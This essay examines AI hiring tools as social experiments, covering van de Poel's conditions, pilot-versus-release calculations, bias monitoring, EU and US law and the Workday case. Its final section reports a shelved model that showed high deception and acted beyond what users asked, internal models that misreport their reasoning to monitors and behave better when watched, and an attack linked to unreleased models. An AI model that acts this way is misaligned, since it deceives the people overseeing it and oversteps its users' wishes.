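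He therefore starts from four broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He sorted the articles of three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule) and found that these principles covered nearly all of the obligations in them. Adapting those obligations to technology gave him sixteen conditions:

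| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits remains. 2. Someone monitors the data and risks while protecting privacy. 3. The people in charge can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to. 4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable. 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. 6. The set-up stays flexible and does not lock society in. 7. The experiment does not weaken society's ability to recover from surprises. |
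| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. 9. Everyone knows who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The people affected know about the experiment. 11. A democratically legitimate body has approved it. 12. The people affected can influence how it runs. 13. They can withdraw. |
| Acting justly | 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or gain particular benefits. 15. The distribution of hazards and benefits is fair. 16. Any harm is reversible or, failing that, brings compensation. |

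The medical codes require the benefits to outweigh the risks, but van de Poel's eighth condition requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit, because nobody can calculate the balance when some of the risks are unknown. The ninth has no exact counterpart in the medical codes, because a clinical trial has an identifiable experimenter. A hiring model may involve an AI company, a software vendor and an employer, and each may assume that one of the others is checking for bias. The eleventh replaces individual consent with collective approval. A majority could then approve an experiment that sacrifices a minority, and the last five conditions are meant to prevent that.

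A developer alone can meet the conditions about scale and monitoring, but those about autonomy depend on how other people use the model. Applicants usually cannot avoid an employer's screening model without giving up on the job, unless the employer offers human review. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies the framework to AI at work, adds that people often use technology in ways its designers did not intend. A pilot in which trained recruiters follow the instructions may therefore reveal little about how busy managers will use the same model.

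Some philosophers doubt that a release counts as an experiment. According to the *Editors' Overview* of a collection on experiments and new technologies, Kroes argues that "control" loses its usual scientific meaning in systems that include people and institutions. Schiaffonati suggests that control can also come afterwards, through correcting a technology already in use. If a company gives its model to whichever clients ask first and never compares their applicants with anyone else's, it exposes people to risk without learning much about the model's fairness. Van de Poel accepts that releases are often experiments only by accident, and his conditions are meant to make them deliberate.

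He also says that each condition is a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, not an item on a checklist, and that experience may show that some need revising. This is sensible for a framework that covers everything from self-driving cars to synthetic biology, but it leaves room for abuse, since a company that wants to skip a condition can usually find a reason that seems stronger. Working through the numbers does not remove that danger, but it shows which assumptions a decision depends on.

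### How much a clean test leaves open

A hiring tool that passes 3,000 randomly chosen test cases without a failure has a failure rate of at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If 100,000 people then apply through the tool, it could still fail up to 100 of them.

A group that makes up 2% of applicants would have 2,000 members among the 100,000. If the failures were spread evenly, about two would affect that group. But all 100 could affect it, which would make its failure rate 5% (100/2,000) and everyone else's zero. The test cannot rule this out with confidence, because it included only about 60 people from the group.

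To show that the group's own rate is probably below 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 clean cases from that group. A random sample would need 150,000 cases to include that many, so collecting them deliberately takes much less work. Deliberate collection works only for groups the developer has thought of and can identify, and it assumes that the tester recognises a failure. If the test's labels are biased, as with the tweets in African American English (AAE), a wrongful rejection may count as a correct answer.

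### Comparing full release, a pilot and holding back

A second invented example shows what a developer might do about the remaining uncertainty. A tool would bring 300 units of benefit if everyone used it, but there is a 30% chance that it has a hidden fault that would cause 1,500 units of harm. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of

300 − 0.3 × 1,500 = −150.

Withholding it is worth 0, so on these figures the developer should not release the tool to everyone. (Adding up gains and losses in this way is itself open to objection, because the people harmed may not be those who benefit.)

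Now suppose the developer first uses the tool on 5% of cases in a pilot. If the tool has the fault, the pilot has an 80% chance of revealing it, in which case the developer withdraws the tool for good. If the pilot reveals no fault, the developer uses the tool on all cases. A faulty tool still brings its benefit, so its net value is 300 − 1,500 = −1,200 for all cases and −60 for the 5% in the pilot.

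| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has no fault, and everyone gets it | 70% | 300 |
| The pilot reveals the fault, and the developer withdraws the tool | 24% | −60 |
| The pilot misses the fault, and everyone gets the tool | 6% | −1,200 |

The pilot's expected value is 0.70 × 300 − 0.24 × 60 − 0.06 × 1,200 = 123.6. The pilot is better than withholding the tool, even though releasing it to everyone at once is worse.

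The advantage comes entirely from the chance of catching the fault. If d is that chance, catching a fault saves the 1,140 units that the other 95% of cases would have lost, so

value of the pilot = −150 + 0.3 × 1,140 × d = −150 + 342d.

This is above 0 only if d is more than about 44%. A developer less likely than that to notice the fault should withhold the tool, because the pilot would mostly just delay a harmful release. Full release is better than withholding only if the chance of a fault is below 300/1,500, or 20%.

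Van de Poel does not ask developers to balance risks against benefits because, in practice, nobody knows whether the chance of a hidden fault is 30%. But a decision may not require an exact figure. If the chance of detecting a fault is 80%, the pilot is better than withholding the model whenever the chance of a fault is below 51%. Two people who put the chance of a fault at 25% and 45% would both choose the pilot.

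### Where finding artifacts changes the decision

Methods for finding dataset artifacts can affect this calculation in two ways. If a search before release finds nothing, a hidden fault is less likely. During the pilot, knowing what to look for raises the chance of catching a fault.

The experiment in which graduate students searched for planted artifacts gives a rough idea of the first effect. With the best method, training-feature attribution, they found 47.0% of the artifacts. Suppose a search for the hiring tool's fault has the same success rate and finds nothing. The chance that the tool has a fault and the search missed it is 0.30 × 0.53 = 0.159, and the chance that it has none is 0.70. After the clean search, the probability of a fault is 0.159/(0.159 + 0.70), or 18.5%, which is just below the 20% limit, and full release is now worth about +22.

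With integrated gradients, the students found only 31.6%. If a search with that success rate found nothing, there would still be a 22.7% chance of a fault, and full release would be worth −40. So the difference between the two methods could reverse the decision. Relying on this result would be unwise, because the students knew that an artifact was there and a developer would not. But the calculation does show that a method can be useful even if it is far from foolproof.

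A pilot would still be the better choice after either search. After the more successful one, it would be worth about +191 if it still caught 80% of the remaining faults. That rate may be too optimistic, because a fault the search missed may also be harder to notice in use. If the same people check the same few groups in both the search and the pilot, they will overlook the same things. The pilot adds most when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as complaints from applicants or comparisons between groups that the search did not consider.

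Finding the cause of a fault could help in a third way, by making a repair possible. If the developer could always correct a fault that the pilot revealed and then release the tool to the other 95% of cases, those cases would bring 285 units instead of nothing. The value of the original pilot would rise by 0.24 × 285, or 68, to 192. Existing corrections have a mixed record, so 192 is an upper limit, and a repaired tool would need a new pilot.

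### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that the pilot never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly found a fault in a sound tool 20% of the time, the developer would lose 285 units in 0.70 × 0.20 = 14% of cases, and the pilot's value would fall from 124 to 84, which is still better than withholding the tool. But if the chance of a fault were only 5%, a pilot with the same false alarm rate would be worth 216, compared with 225 for immediate full release. A developer with good evidence that a tool is safe can therefore gain more by releasing it immediately than by testing it further.

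The example also treats time as free, although every month of the pilot delays the benefits of a sound tool.

Two further assumptions favour the pilot. The first is that harm is proportional to the number of cases, but some harm is not, for instance if the pilot's recommendations become training data for other models. The second is that the fault shows up in time. Over 40 rounds of the hiring game, language models came to prefer certain invented villages for certain jobs. A pilot that looked only at each model's first few decisions would have missed these preferences.

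A larger pilot catches more faults but exposes more people to them. If x is the share of cases in the pilot, its value is −150 + 360 × d × (1 − x). The detection rates below are invented, but they follow the likely pattern, in which each increase in size adds less:

| Share of cases in the pilot | Chance of catching the fault | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | +28 |
| 5% | 80% | +124 |
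| 20% | 90% | +109 |
| 50% | 99% | +28 |

Testing half the population to be almost certain of catching a fault is no better here than testing 1% and missing half the faults. Several stages can do better than one, because each stage needs to catch only the faults that earlier, smaller stages missed. This is the reasoning behind van de Poel's condition about scaling up deliberately.

### Watching for unfairness during a pilot

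A pilot could plausibly have an 80% chance of catching a fault that affects everyone, such as a tool that crashes. Unfair bias is harder to detect because it may affect few of the people in the pilot. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 14% of the qualified applicants from one group and 8% of all others, and the pilot includes 100 qualified applicants from that group. The developer decides to investigate if the tool wrongly rejects at least 15 of them. If the group's true rate were 8%, chance alone would trigger an investigation only 1.3% of the time. But at the actual rate of 14%, the pilot would trigger one only 43% of the time, just under the 44% needed to make a pilot worthwhile for the tool in the earlier example.

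With 400 qualified applicants from the group and a limit of 45 wrongful rejections, the chance of detecting the fault rises to about 95%, and false alarms remain about as rare as before. So the make-up of a pilot can matter more than its total size. But including more people from a group to protect it also exposes more of them to the fault, which is hard to reconcile with van de Poel's conditions on vulnerable people and a fair distribution of hazards.

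Developers can avoid much of this conflict by running the tool in the background first. Recruiters make every decision as usual while the tool records what it would have recommended, so nobody loses a job because of the tool. This also satisfies the condition that developers first use any other reasonable means of learning about the risks. But a background run cannot show how people respond to the tool's advice, and they may follow it even when it is severely biased.

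Someone also has to find out which rejections were wrong. An employer sees how well its new staff perform but not how well the applicants it rejected would have performed. Unless a person reviews a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the tool's recommendation, the developer can compare selection rates between groups but not error rates. The reviewers may also be biased, so their disagreement with the tool is a reason to investigate, not proof that the tool is wrong.

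It helps to decide in advance what result will stop the pilot and who has the authority to stop it, because otherwise a company that has already paid for the tool can explain away each bad result. Monitoring also has to continue after full release, because a new version of the underlying language model may behave differently and the people applying may change.

### What the law requires in Europe

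Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to examine their datasets for biases that are likely to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not moderating social media posts, so the duty would not cover a platform's toxicity classifier.

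The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

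One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they had published only one such standard by October 2026, on how providers manage quality. This leaves open what counts as an adequate search for bias. The experiments on finding artifacts show why that needs defining, since a developer could rank words by their correlation with the label, find only insults, and report that nothing in the data concerned any group.

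The Omnibus also made it easier to look for bias. Comparing error rates by race requires knowing people's race, and European law restricts the use of such sensitive data. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, describes a new Article 4a that allows providers of high-risk systems to process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, and they must restrict re-use of the data, keep it secure and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The permission also extends to other AI systems and models. According to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, so developers can use the wider permission well before the duty to examine their data begins.

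This change addresses an obstacle that arose, for example, in the study of the pymetrics hiring software, where most applicants had not reported their race. But the requirement to delete the data may cause trouble later, because checking whether a bias has come back after an update would mean collecting the same information again.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has mainly gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponing the demands does not reduce them. People who think the Act demands too little can also object to the delay, because employers will meanwhile keep using screening tools without a duty under the Act to examine the data behind them.

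The regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which developers can test a system under a regulator's supervision, is the part of the Act closest to van de Poel's idea. Each member state should have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, four months before the rules on hiring tools apply. A sandbox can provide the supervision and containment that the sixteen conditions require, but it gives the job applicants in a test no say in how the test runs.

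### The Workday case and American state rules

In the United States, the main test of existing law is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage and screen applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

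In 2024, the court decided that a software company can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools, and in 2025 it allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss further claims. Sellers (2026) treats this decision as a warning to employers in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The surviving claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*.

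Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to the case. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd" for a company based in California. She said that, on that reasoning, Workday might instead have to answer to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world".

The court's refusal in June to dismiss the claims lets them go forward but does not establish that the software discriminated. The case matters here because it could make vendors liable. If only employers were liable, the company that built a shared tool would have little reason to look for a fault that no single employer could see. An employer that receives one application from Mobley cannot tell that the same software has turned him down elsewhere, but the vendor can. Holding vendors liable would also help meet van de Poel's condition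 that responsibilities be clear.

Several American rules deal with hiring tools directly. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 forbid employers to use automated systems that discriminate and require them to keep related records for four years. If someone brings a claim, whether the employer tested for bias is relevant. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions. New York City's law, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools at least once a year.

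The New York audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a tool can pass without being tested for age, disability or dialect. Age and disability are two of the three grounds on which Mobley is suing. None of the three sets of rules requires an employer to start with a small pilot. They rely mostly on notice, records and the threat of a lawsuit. A lawsuit can compensate people for harm, but usually only after the tool is in full use.

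### Models that developers held back in 2026

Developers sometimes decide against releasing a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that the model was due in October and would have appeared in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

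The decision shows that a large developer can hold back a model it has already announced as the state of the art, based on tests of its behaviour rather than an understanding of its mechanism. OpenAI made the decision itself, using its own tests and standard, whereas van de Poel's framework would require a democratically legitimate body to have a say.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports similar doubts inside the leading companies, citing more than two dozen sources who say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some employees think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic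 said it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Anthropic's spokesperson added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a problem for the simple calculation above, where withholding was valued at 0 as if a tool that nobody outside the company can use could not harm anyone outside it. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a company keeps using a model internally, withholding it from the public reduces the number of people it can affect but may still have a negative value.

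The reports of deception also weaken the case for a pilot. Researchers told Mills that some advanced internal models leave out their reasoning or give a misleading account of it to the people monitoring them. If a model behaves better when watched, a pilot is less likely to reveal its faults, and if the chance of detecting them falls below some threshold, it is better to withhold the model.

These cases concern safety more than fairness. A model can misjudge applicants who write in AAE without deceiving anyone or exceeding its instructions, so it could pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.
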